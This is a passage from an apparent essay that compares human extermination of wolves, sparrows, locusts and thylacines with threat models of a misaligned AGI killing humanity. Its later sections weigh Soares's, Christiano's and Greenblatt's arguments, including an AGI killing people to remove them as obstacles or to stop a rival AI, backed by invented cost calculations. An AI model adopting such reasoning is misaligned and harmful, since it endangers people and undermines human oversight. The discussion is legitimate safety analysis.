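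The Survey had its own reasons to continue. Dunlap describes how predator control gave it regular funding and supporters who would defend it before congressional committees. Woolgrowers paid a significant part of the cost and came to set the policy. As wolves disappeared, the programme's main target became the coyote, and by the early 1970s it was killing between 60,000 and 100,000 coyotes a year. In 1966, the state and federal governments spent $329,800 on predator control in Montana, which Curnow says far exceeded the losses anyone attributed to predators. Officials replied that the predators would become a menace if the killing stopped. They might have been right, but they could use the same argument to justify the programme indefinitely, however few animals were left.

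### Did hatred cause the campaign?

Curnow gives two accounts of the origin of stockmen's hatred of wolves. In his introduction, settlers bring it from Europe, where people had feared wolves for centuries. In his chapters on Montana, it grows during the fight for bounties, as ranchers publicise their losses and become angrier with every report. The two accounts are compatible. Settlers may well have arrived disliking wolves, but they paid little attention to them for the first forty years of the cattle industry. The main change in the late 1880s was better record-keeping. After the terrible winter of 1886–87, ranchers fenced their land, kept their herds closer and counted them properly, and they noticed how many animals were missing.

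Ranchers hated wolves partly because they mistook the way wolves fed their young for malice. A pack with pups hunts close to its den and prefers fresh meat, so over several weeks it leaves a number of half-eaten carcasses in a small area. A rancher who found them all at once might think the wolves had killed for fun. Wolves also often begin eating an animal before it is dead, which made the killings look worse.

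Wolves were declining by 1900, but hostility toward them persisted. The White Wolf of the Judith Basin, one of several late survivors with names and reputations, supposedly killed $15,000 worth of livestock between 1925 and 1932. So in Montana, hostility was more a product of the campaign than its cause, although it helped keep the campaign going and made ranchers slow to notice that they were winning.

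### Cruelty beyond what killing required

The best evidence of hatred is how some people killed wolves. The historian Jon Coleman's *Vicious: Wolves and Men in America* (2004) begins with an Ohio farmer whom the naturalist John James Audubon visited in the winter of 1814. As *How the Wolf Became Bad* (Lehman, 2006) retells the story, the farmer had caught three wolves in a pit. He climbed in with only a knife, and the wolves cowered. He cut their hamstrings, lifted them out one by one and set his dogs on them before shooting them. He told Audubon that he was "paying them off in full".

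Wolves had taken nearly all of the farmer's sheep that autumn, and one of his colts, so he had good reason to want them dead. But they were already helpless in the pit, and he could have shot them there if he had only wanted to remove an obstacle. His remark suggests that he wanted them to suffer for what they had done, which is hostility in the strict sense. He and Audubon also enjoyed watching the dogs, as people have enjoyed watching animals fight without having anything against them.

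Guterman interviewed Coleman in *Americans' Brutal Near-Extermination of the Wolf* about why Americans tortured wolves they could simply have killed. People dragged wolves behind horses and left out meat with fishhooks inside. *The Christian Century* adds that people set captured wolves on fire or released them with their mouths wired shut.

Coleman's explanation is that settlers felt they were losing control. New land often disappointed them, and killing a wolf restored some kind of order. He also points to folklore. In a common story, wolves close in on a lone traveller at night and threaten to eat him. Circle hunts reversed these roles. The whole community surrounded a forest, walked inwards killing every wild animal it met, and often feasted afterwards on the bounty money. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and The Christian Century's reviewer thought that Coleman never explained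 why killing the wolves was not enough.

These cases may not be typical of the campaign, because a historian who sets out to explain cruelty will naturally collect the cruellest examples. Strychnine and den hunting killed a great many wolves, and a man who poisoned a carcass and rode away did not stay to enjoy the animals' suffering. Strychnine causes a horrible death, but wolfers used it because it was cheap and left the skin intact. Some people may have used even the fishhooks mainly because they made an inexpensive trap.

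The cruelty shows that many people hated wolves, but it doesn't show that hatred wiped them out. If everyone had killed wolves quickly and with regret, the wolves would have disappeared just as fast, or perhaps faster, since nobody would have spent time torturing them.

Some of the last hunters did express regret. *The Last Stand of the Pack* (1929), by Arthur Carhart with Stanley Young of the Biological Survey, tells how government hunters tracked down the last wolves in Colorado. It gives the wolves names, such as Old Lefty and Rags the Digger, and calls them outlaws and murderers. People use such words for someone who deserves punishment, not for a flood or a disease. But the book also expresses admiration for the wolves' cunning and regret that they are nearly gone. Coleman thinks that such "last wolf" stories undermined the old hostility and prepared people to sympathise with wolves.

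Describing wolves as criminals also helped the Survey justify sending salaried men after single animals, sometimes for months. The poster that listed the Survey's kill count also included a claim, based on the word of stockmen, that the Custer Wolf of South Dakota had destroyed $25,000 worth of cattle in seven years. Young's hunters killed wolves whether they hated or admired them. Likewise, an AGI that spoke respectfully of the people in its way would not necessarily be less dangerous to them.

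### Japan's wolves

If settlers in America had always disliked wolves, it is hard to know how much that dislike contributed to the animals' extermination. Japan is a useful comparison because many people there had revered wolves. Brett Walker's history *The Lost Wolves of Japan* describes farmers who worshipped the wolf as the Large-Mouthed Pure God and left food near its dens. They had a practical reason, since wolves ate the deer and boar that ate their crops. *On the Extinction of the Japanese Wolf* (Knight, 1997) collects stories from mountain villages about the "sending wolf", which follows a traveller through the forest at night and sees him safely home. In some versions, the wolf may attack if the traveller stumbles.

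Attitudes worsened in the eighteenth century, when rabies spread through the country and infected wolves came into villages and attacked people. Communities organised large hunts, which Walker describes as highly ritualised, to rid the land of wolves, which many people thought were demons. These communities had better reason for their fear than most American colonists did.

Ranching led to a more systematic campaign against wolves. In the 1870s, the government set up horse and cattle ranches on the northern island of Hokkaido with help from American advisers, including Edwin Dun, who came from an Ohio ranching family. The Niikappu ranch lost 90 foals to wolves within a week, according to One Hundred Mountains' *A history of Japan's wolves packs some hard-hitting ecological lessons* (2011). The wolves may have been starving, because hard winters and new venison canneries had reduced the number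 of deer. Ranchers put out strychnine, and the authorities paid seven yen for a pelt or a set of feet. By 1889 there were no wolves left on Hokkaido.

Walker writes that Japan created "a culture of wolf hatred". If he is right about the order of events, people there learned to hate wolves because they had started raising livestock. Much of the older reverence for wolves depended on their usefulness to grain farmers, whom they helped by eating hoofed animals. That reverence did not protect wolves when the government wanted horses and beef instead, because the same appetite then made them pests.

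The cause of the wolf's extinction on Honshu, the main island, is less certain. The New York Review of Books attributes the killing of Japan's last wolf there in 1905 to guns, traps and strychnine. Knight reports the official explanation, that diseases such as rabies wiped out the Honshu wolf, and villagers around that time did see many dead and sick wolves. Deliberate killing and disease probably both contributed. Northern prefectures were certainly trying to kill wolves. Iwate introduced a bounty in 1875, and hunters killed 201 wolves in six years.

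The killing of wolves on Hokkaido was out of proportion to the damage, at least in its geographic extent. Losing ninety foals in a week was serious for a ranch and a good reason to kill the wolves around it or guard the foals better, but it did not justify killing every wolf on an island of about 80,000 square kilometres, most of which had no ranches. Japan now has so many deer that they have stripped the vegetation from hills in many mountain regions.

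### China's war on sparrows

In 1958, the Chinese government mobilised people across the country to kill four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. The first three spread disease. Sparrows were included because they ate grain, and Mao Zedong wanted more of it for the Great Leap Forward, his drive to industrialise China and collectivise its farms within a few years.

Whole cities took part. People banged pots and drums and waved flags to keep sparrows from landing, until the exhausted birds fell out of the sky. People also shot sparrows, pulled down their nests and smashed their eggs. Official tallies of the dead ranged from hundreds of millions to nearly two billion, though officials inflated figures of every kind during those years.

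Unlike wolves, sparrows had never attacked people, and there was no long tradition of stories about their wickedness. The government decided that they were reducing the country's food supply, and the hostility in its posters and slogans began with the campaign. Many of the children beating drums were probably having fun, and many adults would have been unwise to refuse to take part.

Some Chinese biologists had warned against the plan before it began. Sparrows eat grain, but they also eat insects and feed large numbers of them to their chicks. The ornithologist Cheng Tso-hsin examined the stomachs of hundreds of sparrows, essentially the method Merriam's staff had used to clear the crow and the skunk of blame. He found that the sparrows' diet depended on the season. With the sparrows gone, insects multiplied in the fields. Scientists presented the evidence to the leadership, and in 1960 Mao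 took sparrows off the list and replaced them with bedbugs.

Mao's government killed sparrows to protect its grain, and it stopped when it learned that sparrows helped protect the grain by eating insects. It did not need to feel sorry for the birds to stop, but it would have continued if it had hated them for their own sake.

By then, killing the sparrows had done far more harm than the sparrows had. Famine killed tens of millions of people in China between 1959 and 1961, mainly because the state took too much grain from the countryside and disrupted farming. The economist Eyal Frank and colleagues (2025) compared counties that had been good sparrow habitat with counties that had not. They estimated that killing the sparrows accounted for almost a fifth of the fall in the country's crop production and nearly two million deaths.

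## Habitat clearing, and how it led to extermination

Campaigns like those against wolves and sparrows probably caused only a small share of the extinctions people are responsible for. People wiped out many more species accidentally, by clearing land and bringing animals to new places. But clearing land also helped start some of the campaigns, because animals that had lost their usual food began eating livestock.

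### How much extinction each pattern explains

Kristen Saban and John Wiens, biologists at the University of Arizona, studied 912 species of plants and animals that died out in the past 500 years. Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* that most lived only on islands, where the usual cause was invasive species that people had brought from elsewhere. On continents, the main cause was habitat loss. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) adds that three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in fresh water. According to Anthony (2025), in *Extinctions and Optimism*, Saban and Wiens estimate that habitat loss and invasive species together caused more than two-thirds of the extinctions.

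Most of this destruction was a side effect. Ships brought rats accidentally. Sailors often left goats and pigs on islands so that later crews would have meat, but they had no wish to harm the local birds and plants.

The Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of species at risk, gives a more detailed breakdown. *The IUCN Red List and invasive alien species* (Smith, 2020) analysed 33,115 species from groups that experts had assessed completely, such as birds, mammals and amphibians. Assessors can list several threats for one species, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

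| Threat | Share of the 291 extinct species | Share of the 6,657 threatened species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invasive species | 56.7% | 25.5% |
| Biological resource use (hunting, fishing, collecting, logging) | 46.4% | 68.5% |
| Agriculture and aquaculture | 22.0% | 63.5% |
| Changes to natural systems, such as dams | 10.0% | 22.1% |
| Housing and commercial development | 5.5% | 34.9% |

The table has no separate row for deliberate extermination. The Red List has a category called "persecution/control", for killing animals because people fear them or consider them pests, but it is a subdivision of biological resource use, and Smith gives only the combined figure. Persecution therefore played a part in at most 46.4% of these extinctions, and probably far fewer, because that figure also includes every species that people ate, wore, collected or cut down for timber. *Hunting and persecution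 drive mammal declines in Iran* describes the role of direct killing in the present extinction crisis as poorly quantified.

*The decline of mammal functional and evolutionary diversity worldwide* (Brodie, Williams and Garner, 2021) comes closest to a direct comparison, though it covers only land mammals. It measures how much habitat loss, harvesting and conflict with people each reduce the variety of roles that mammals play in nature and the amount of evolutionary history they represent. Habitat loss and harvesting were by far the biggest causes of decline. In this report's terms, side effects (habitat loss) and use (harvesting) caused much more of the decline than obstacle removal (conflict with people).

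In a few clear cases, people exterminated a whole species largely because they thought it was a pest. Goat herders on Guadalupe, an island off Mexico, shot and poisoned the local caracara, a bird of prey, because they believed it killed young goats. It was gone soon after 1900. Sheep farmers in the Falkland Islands poisoned a wolf-like animal, the islands' only native land mammal, which fur hunters had already made scarce. Both species lived on islands, where hunters could reach every animal.

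Island species are also more vulnerable to careless harm. Since 1500, 236 (3.12%) of the land vertebrate species that lived only on islands have died out, compared with 72 (0.30%) of other land vertebrate species, according to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 76% of the genera (groups of closely related species) that had died out lived only on islands. They note that on the mainland, overexploitation and habitat loss matter at least as much as invasive species.

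Any count of extinct species will miss some deliberate and some careless killing. It leaves out the American wolf campaign because wolves survived in Canada, Alaska and a corner of the Midwest. But it probably misses many more careless extinctions, since people can't set out to exterminate a species they have never noticed. Mongabay reports that experts have formally assessed only about 7.5% of known plant and animal species. Snails leave shells behind, so researchers can check for unrecorded losses. *Extinction accounts* cites shell studies that found at least twice as many probable mollusc extinctions as the Red List has recorded.

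The threats have also changed. Invasive species contributed to more than half of the extinctions in Smith's data but affect only a quarter of the species now in danger, while roughly the reverse is true of agriculture. Saban told Stolte that past extinctions are "weak and unreliable predictors" of the risk a group faces now. Extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since slowed, partly because conservation has worked. Writers on AI who compare people to animals in the path of a bulldozer are describing what endangers most species today. The species that died out over the past 500 years were more likely to be island birds or snails threatened by introduced predators such as rats.

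### The Rocky Mountain locust

Farmers on the Great Plains tried to exterminate the locust. In 1877, Missouri offered a dollar for a bushel of young locusts in March but only ten cents by June, when the insects had grown and a bushel held far fewer of them. Nebraska made able-bodied men spend days killing locusts or pay a fine. These measures probably made little difference. At their height, the swarms totalled an estimated 15 trillion insects, according to the Times Higher Education review of Jeffrey Lockwood's *Locust* (2004).

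Farmers were also fighting in the wrong place. Swarms flew onto the Plains and bred there for a few years, but their descendants always died out. Lockwood, an entomologist at the University of Wyoming, and his colleague Larry DeBrey argued in 1990 that the species depended on much smaller areas in the mountains.

A locust is a grasshopper that develops into a swarming form when crowded and otherwise lives a solitary life. Lockwood and DeBrey's explanation, like Extinct and Endangered, places the locust's disappearance in one of its solitary periods. They concluded that between outbreaks the species shrank back to river valleys, mainly in Montana and Idaho. In the 1880s, settlers were moving into the same valleys for the water and good soil. The locust laid its eggs just below the surface, where a plough could break them up or bury them too deep for the young to get out. Irrigation could drown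 the eggs, and cattle and sheep trampled the ground and ate the plants.

Lockwood has compared the locust to the monarch butterfly, which spreads across much of North America in summer but winters in a few patches of forest, many of them in Mexico. Someone with a chainsaw could do more harm to monarchs in those forests than all the gardeners in the United States could with insecticide.

The evidence for this account is circumstantial. Farmers took over most of the valleys where nineteenth-century entomologists had found the locust living permanently, and the locust vanished soon afterward, but nobody saw the last ones die. The date is also uncertain, since the encyclopedia article *Rocky Mountain locust* puts the last specimen in 1904, not 1902. It adds that collectors had kept very few because nobody expected such a common insect to disappear.

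Other researchers suggested that the locust had not died out, and was only the swarming form of a grasshopper that still lives in the region. This was reasonable, because crowding can change a locust's colour and shape so much that the two forms look like different species. But Lockwood found consistent anatomical differences between the locust and its living relatives, and DNA from preserved specimens later also pointed to a separate species.

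Other changes could also have weakened the locust. The climate was warming after some cold centuries. The bison had gone, and with them the grazing and trampling that had shaped the grassland. Farmers were planting alfalfa, on which young locusts grow poorly. But these changes were gradual and spread across half a continent, so they explain less well than ploughing why the species disappeared from its whole range within about 25 years. Alfalfa is perhaps the most plausible of the three, and it could have added to the effect of ploughing. Unless the climate was mainly responsible, people wiped out the locust through something they did for other reasons.

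Government entomologists advised farmers to plough up locust eggs wherever they found them. Some settlers in the valleys probably ploughed partly for that reason, but most were just preparing a field. Farmers hated the locust and were delighted to see it go, yet they seem to have destroyed it mainly by growing crops in places where few of them were trying to kill it. Someone who knew only that farmers hated locusts and that none were left would probably conclude that the bounties had worked.

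### The thylacine

The thylacine was a striped, dog-like marsupial that hunted kangaroos and wallabies in Tasmania. British settlers arrived in 1803 and soon began raising sheep. In 1886, Tasmania's parliament voted, by 12 to 11, to pay £1 for each dead adult thylacine and ten shillings for a young one. The government paid 2,184 bounties between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in Hobart in 1936.

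Researchers disagreed about whether the bounties were enough to wipe out the thylacine, although the case looks like deliberate extermination. Bounty claims collapsed after 1905, and some thought an epidemic must have struck. In a 2003 model by the economists Erwin Bulte, Richard Horan and Jason Shogren, thylacines survived the recorded hunting.

*No need for disease* (Prowse, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) tested two kinds of model. The first simulated thylacines alone. It followed births and deaths from 1753 to 1935, with random good and bad years, and subtracted the animals that hunters turned in for the bounty. It also removed all the land settlers had taken, which reduced the thylacine's range by 46%. Estimates of the original population run from 2,000 to 4,000, so the researchers tried five starting sizes and ran each simulation 1,000 times. They counted the species as extinct if it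 fell to 50 animals or fewer.

With the recorded number of bounties, thylacines died out in 26.6% of the runs that started with 2,000 animals, in 0.4% of those that started with 2,500, and in none that started with more. An epidemic that raised death rates by 20% for a few years made little difference. To get extinction from larger populations, the researchers had to assume that people had killed twice as many thylacines as the records show, that inbreeding weakened the survivors, and that the last animals had trouble finding mates. Under these assumptions, thylacines died out in all the runs that started with 2,000 animals, but in only 20.3% of those that started with 4,000. Adding a severe epidemic, which raised death rates by 40%, increased the figure for 4,000 animals to 78.1%.

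The second kind of model included the thylacine's food. Rainfall and grazing determined how much grass there was, which determined how many kangaroos and wallabies could live on it, and their numbers determined how many thylacines survived. The researchers ran the model for 500 simulated years before adding the settlers, who hunted thylacines and their prey, cleared land and brought in sheep. A sheep eats roughly 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as a kangaroo, and by the middle of the twentieth century Tasmania had more than two million sheep.

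In these simulations, thylacine numbers had fallen by an average of 52% before the bounty law passed, compared with 38% in the first kind of model, even though the second kind removed far less habitat, about 17% by 1935. Sheep had therefore already helped to halve the population by the time the law passed. The second kind could reproduce the extinction without any disease, across the whole range of starting populations. With only moderate competition from sheep, it did so about as readily as the first kind did with a severe epidemic.

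Nobody ever measured how fast wild thylacines bred or died, so Prowse and colleagues borrowed birth rates from Tasmanian devils and death rates from spotted hyenas. They also assumed that sheep were not an important food for thylacines. Every simulation included at least the recorded number of bounty kills, so they cannot be used to determine whether sheep alone would have driven the species extinct. They do make it plausible that side effects and deliberate killing together were enough.

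There is little evidence that losing its prey drove the thylacine to attack sheep, and that these attacks led to the bounty. Robert Paddle, who wrote a history of the extinction, found only six published accounts that described thylacines preying on sheep in any detail, the last from 1871. No official report on Tasmania's sheep industry listed the animal as even a minor threat. By the late 1800s, most of the thylacines killed for the bounty came from areas away from the best grazing land. They may have had little to do with sheep, or farmers may have already cleared them from the pastures.

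Prowse and colleagues say that a small fraction of graziers grossly exaggerated the thylacine's killing of sheep. If they are right, the thylacine was barely an obstacle to anyone. Graziers who were losing sheep for other reasons blamed it, and the government paid to have it killed. Moving away or becoming harmless would have saved the thylacine only if people had noticed the change and believed it.

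### From bison to wolf bounties

The evidence that losing prey led to conflict is better for wolves on the northern Plains. For thousands of years, they had eaten calves and weak adults from the bison herds. The hide hunters of the 1870s and early 1880s at first made food easier to get, because wolves could live on the skinned carcasses instead of hunting, although wolfers poisoned some of them.

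This ended when the bison ran out. Market hunters were also shooting elk, deer and pronghorn, so wolves had less other prey. Meanwhile, ranchers were filling the empty grassland with cattle, which were slower than deer, less dangerous than adult bison and mostly unguarded. Wolves continued to eat the most common large grazing animal on the range, which was now the ranchers' cattle.

Within about a decade, people in Montana went from seeing wolves as a source of pelts to seeing them as an obstacle. There is no sign that the wolves' habits had changed or that people had come to hate them, and no one had killed the bison to starve the wolves.

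The dates do not fit this sequence perfectly. Montana passed its first bounty in 1883, the same year hunters finished off the last big northern herd, so ranchers can hardly have been reacting to what wolves did after that herd was gone. But cattle had already replaced bison in much of the territory. Ranchers complained much more loudly in the late 1880s, when the bison were gone everywhere and ranchers had begun to count their animals properly. Hungrier wolves and better records would both have increased the reported losses, and their effects are hard to separate.

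Hokkaido had a similar history at almost the same time. Wolves there attacked ranchers' foals after deer became scarce. In New England, however, colonists were paying bounties for wolves long before they could have used up the region's deer. Unguarded livestock is evidently enough to start a conflict, although a shortage of other prey probably makes it worse.

### How displacement leads to extermination

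The wolf's history suggests how careless destruction can turn into deliberate extermination. People take over land or food without considering the animals that depend on it. Some of the animals survive by eating whatever people have put in its place, which gives people a reason to kill them that they didn't have before. By then there are usually fewer animals left, so a campaign that would have failed against the original population may succeed.

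If an AGI displaced people in this way, they would probably resist much sooner than wolves did, and the AGI might then kill them on purpose, even if it had ignored them at first.

There are signs of the same process today. *Prey depletion as a threat to the world's large carnivores* reports that 27% of the prey species of threatened large carnivores are also threatened, compared with 19% for other large carnivores. For tigers, the figure is 50%. Baral's *Anthropogenic mortality of large mammals and trends of conflict over two decades* reports that in Nepal, people caused more deaths among large mammals, such as tigers, leopards, elephants and rhinos, in districts with more farmland and in districts where animals had killed or injured more people. This is consistent with farming pushing animals into conflict with people, who then retaliated, but it is only a correlation. People in farming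 districts may also kill more animals for other reasons, such as poaching.

Nepal also shows that conflict need not end in extermination. Villagers there sometimes kill animals in revenge, but the government does not pay them to do it. It protects tigers, and their number rose from about 120 in 2009 to 355 in 2022, even while tigers were killing people. A Nepali farmer who has lost a buffalo to a tiger can usually ask only for compensation, whereas a Montana rancher in the 1890s could ask the legislature for a bounty and expect to get one. Baral also found fewer deaths among large mammals in districts with higher literacy rates.

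Habitat clearing leads to deliberate extermination only if the displaced animals survive for a while, stay nearby, and do some damage or at least get blamed for it. Most species that people have wiped out never reached that stage. In the locust's case the conflict came first, since farmers were already fighting it when they ploughed up its valleys.

The tree snails of French Polynesia were harmless to people. They were about the size of a fingernail and lived mostly on algae and decaying plants, and islanders made necklaces from their shells. People had also brought the giant African snail to the islands as food, and by the 1970s it was eating crops. Officials released a predator, the rosy wolfsnail, to control it, but the wolfsnail preferred to eat the tree snails. *Extinction accounts* reports that 52% of the tree snails' family died out within about ten years, the fastest extinction on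 record for any family of molluscs. Smith links the rosy wolfsnail to 43 extinctions worldwide, more than goats or pigs.

A deliberate campaign can also cause careless destruction. The officials in French Polynesia were trying to remove an obstacle, and the tree snails died as a side effect. Much the same happened on the Great Plains, where ranchers and government agents spent decades poisoning prairie dogs because the animals ate grass that ranchers wanted for cattle. The black-footed ferret lived almost entirely on prairie dogs and sheltered in their burrows. The ferrets disappeared along with the colonies, and biologists believed the species extinct until a ranch dog in Wyoming brought one home in 1981.

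## Whether an indifferent AGI would kill humans, and by which pattern

People are indifferent to most of the species they share the planet with, and most of those species survive. Hardly anyone cares about the welfare of plankton, for example, but plankton are still abundant. An AGI could therefore be indifferent to people without killing them, and anyone who expects it to kill them has to explain why.

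In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares offered an explanation for why an AI that gave people no weight would not leave them alone.

### Soares's premises

His argument holds only if the AI gives human survival no weight, it can achieve its goals better with more resources, and nothing else stops it from taking the resources people need to live.

In the essay, Soares did not try to prove the first premise. He believes that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that would last as it became far more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. The builders of a humanlike AGI would be trying to make the first premise false.

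The second premise is true for many goals. An AI that wanted to make as much of something as possible, or to learn as much as possible, could always use more energy and matter. One that wanted only to win a game of chess would need very little, though it might still want more computers to be surer of winning. Limited demand for resources can let other species survive, as plankton have partly because people have not found a use for the whole sea.

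Soares argued that an indifferent AI would take Earth's resources as well as mining asteroids, provided they were worth more than the effort of collecting them. He was answering the common objection that an AI could go to space instead, where there is far more energy and matter. He recalled, without having checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy that a square metre receives from sunlight in a day.

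Burning every living thing on Earth would give an AI little energy compared with what it could get from the sun. All life on Earth holds about as much chemical energy as the planet receives from the sun in a day or two, and an AI that captured even a thousandth of the sun's output would collect that much in well under a second. It might still burn forests early on, when it was short of power, but the larger danger is how it would capture the sun's energy. Soares pointed out that if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze, killing people as a side effect.

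The third premise is that nothing would hold the AI back, including profitable trade with people. Soares suggested that people have not taken cows apart to make something better because they do not yet know how, and that cows may become scarce once laboratories can grow meat. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise turn people into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needed no payment. This assumes that the AI is enormously powerful. One commenter on the essay objected that the first AGI to try to kill everyone might fail, which would give people a warning before they faced one that could succeed.

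### Killing people to prevent a rival

Soares's other reason, which does not depend on resources, is that people might build a second superintelligence. MIRI calls this competition for control. He thought the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to make everything it built strong enough to withstand a rival. It would also find killing people easier than watching them closely enough to stop them, because they are clever and would try to evade the surveillance.

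Killing people to stop them from building a rival is obstacle removal by the tests in the four-row table, because the AI would have no reason to kill them if they became permanently unable to build one. Montana's stockmen had a similar worry about leaving any wolves alive.

However, two surviving people could not produce a superintelligence the way two surviving wolves can produce a litter wherever there is enough food, because they would need advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and many specialists. An AI could destroy the chip factories and data centres, then watch for anyone trying to rebuild them. Another commenter argued that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with what is needed to keep the humans alive.

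If guarding people takes so few resources, a strong AI with even a slight reason to spare them would rather guard them than kill them. But an AI with no such reason would choose whichever option used fewer resources, and guarding people forever would use more than killing them once. So Soares's reason holds for the perfectly indifferent AI he had in mind.

### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should have put numbers on the argument. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people.

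Most of that would come from not having to wait. An AI that built as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill many people incidentally, which Christiano considered both more plausible and more important than the loss of the sun. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down by about a month. After that delay, the AI would reach slightly fewer distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying them out of reach. But this happens over billions of years, and a month is less than a ten-billionth of one billion years.

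Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and even on respecting gods that they are fairly sure do not exist. If sparing people took an equally small share of an AI's resources, he argued, the smallest preference for keeping them alive or having them dead would matter more than what it could gain by killing them.

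Christiano's figure of about 50% for billions of deaths reflected several other ways in which people might die:

- AIs that were fighting each other might build recklessly or seize what people needed in order to win. He considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
- A weak AI might kill people during the takeover because it had no other way to be sure they weren't a threat. It might also threaten them to make them back down, and then carry out the threat.
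- An AI might have some goal that conflicted with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre, or it might be impatient or simply dislike people.

Christiano thought it possible, but less likely than any of these, that an AI with no concern for people would kill them incidentally while acquiring resources. He and Soares disagreed about how people would die as well as how likely it was, because much of the killing in Christiano's account is deliberate.

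Soares answered that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He agreed it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expected such an AI to keep an edited version of humanity, and he considered replacing people with that version to be killing them. He said he hadn't thought much about these possibilities.

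### A worked example

How much these disagreements matter depends on the AGI's position. Suppose it expects eventually to control resources worth $1 trillion to it, using dollars only as units. Keeping the Earth habitable would cost it $1,000, a billionth of the total and the top of Christiano's range. Guarding people so that they can't build a rival would cost another $10, and killing them all would cost $1. The weight it gives their survival is the most it would pay to keep them alive.

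If nobody can defeat this AGI, it can keep people alive and harmless for $1,010. If it gives their survival no weight, it saves the money and they die. Nearly all the saving comes from building without regard to the climate, so their deaths are mainly a side effect. If it is willing to pay $2,000 for their survival, which is two billionths of what it expects to have, it spares them.

If the AGI does all its building far out in space, it loses nothing by leaving the Earth alone, and Soares's argument about resources no longer applies. An AGI that gave people no weight would still kill them, because killing them would cost $1 and guarding against them would cost $10. This would be obstacle removal, and the AGI would not do it if it gave people a weight of just over $9.

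Sparing people can cost an AGI far more if they might still defeat it. Suppose they have a 10% chance of stopping it if it leaves them alive, and it would lose everything, worth $1 trillion, if they did. If it first kills most of them with an engineered virus, their chance falls to 4%. Killing them is then worth 6% of $1 trillion, or $60 billion. An AGI that would pay only $2,000 to spare them would kill them, and it would have to care roughly 30 million times as much about them to leave them alone. But if attacking instead raised people's chance of winning from 10% to 15%, even an AGI that gave their lives no weight would leave them alone until it was stronger.

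A competitor can have a similar effect on an AGI that has nothing to fear from people. Suppose two such AGIs are evenly matched and each expects half of the total. If only one slows down to protect the climate, it might end up with 45% instead of 50%, a loss of $50 billion, and it would save no one because its competitor would ruin the climate anyway. If each would pay $2,000 to keep people alive, both would be better off slowing down together, at a cost of about $500 each plus the guards. Without an enforceable agreement, both would keep building and everyone would die as a side effect.

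The dollar figures for the weak AGI and the competing AGIs are invented, and different figures would give different answers. But a small chance of losing a large prize will almost always matter far more to an AGI than a month's delay. An AGI might therefore care enough about people to avoid destroying them carelessly, but not enough to keep it from killing them on purpose if it saw them as a threat.

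There might be one dominant AGI or many. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. Billions of copies of one system might act together, but systems with different goals might not. Rivalry among them would not necessarily protect people. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that colonial powers fought one another constantly while conquering everyone else.

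### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated how many people would die by each route if misaligned AIs took over. He described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He counted people as dead if an AI changed them without consent in a way they would consider as bad as death, such as rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. He defined extinction as the death of every human within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

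| Route | Deaths, if AIs take over | Chance of extinction | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | About 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people die on average | 15% | Mostly side effect, with some use and obstacle removal |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | Obstacle removal |
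| An active wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% | Hatred or use |

Greenblatt put the chance of mass death from industrial expansion at about 25%. He estimated a chance of perhaps 85% that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these gave roughly a 70% chance that such a motive would save people. To reach the 25% figure, he also allowed for a 30% chance that the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to people's survival, and for the possibility that they would not want to expand quickly.

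Greenblatt gave several reasons why a small motive to save people might fail. The AIs might be competing, as in the worked example, or impatient. If the AGI in the example valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait, a month's delay would cost it $10 billion. Or the AIs might intend to save people but never act on it. He noted that human organisations rarely attend to very small priorities unrelated to their main business, even when these would take few resources.

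Greenblatt's extinction figures for the three routes add up to 24%, which he rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the expected death toll. On average, about half of the people alive at the time of a takeover would die. Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion, which supports the usual comparison with land clearing. But he expects the takeover itself to kill almost as many people on average as industrial expansion.

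Greenblatt's 85% rests partly on the possibility that AIs will care about people, and partly on the possibility that others will offer them something in return for keeping people alive. These others could be aliens the AIs meet later, or partners in acausal trade, in which parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough of a reason at about 75%, provided that they took acausal trade seriously and nobody offered more than those who wanted humans alive. Soares, in his reply to Christiano, said that a related idea had looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it closely.

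One reader accepted Greenblatt's reasoning but gave AIs no more than a 10–15% chance of having even a small motive to spare people, and only about a 1% chance of learning one in training. The reader argued that training good enough to make an AI care about real people would probably also have prevented a takeover. This is a good reason to think an AI that took over would care less about people than most AIs do. But human concern is rarely all or nothing, so someone willing to rob a stranger might still not want to kill him.

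In his later comment, Greenblatt was less optimistic. He put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at about 35%, with perhaps a 25% chance of something like extinction.

### How an AI might care slightly

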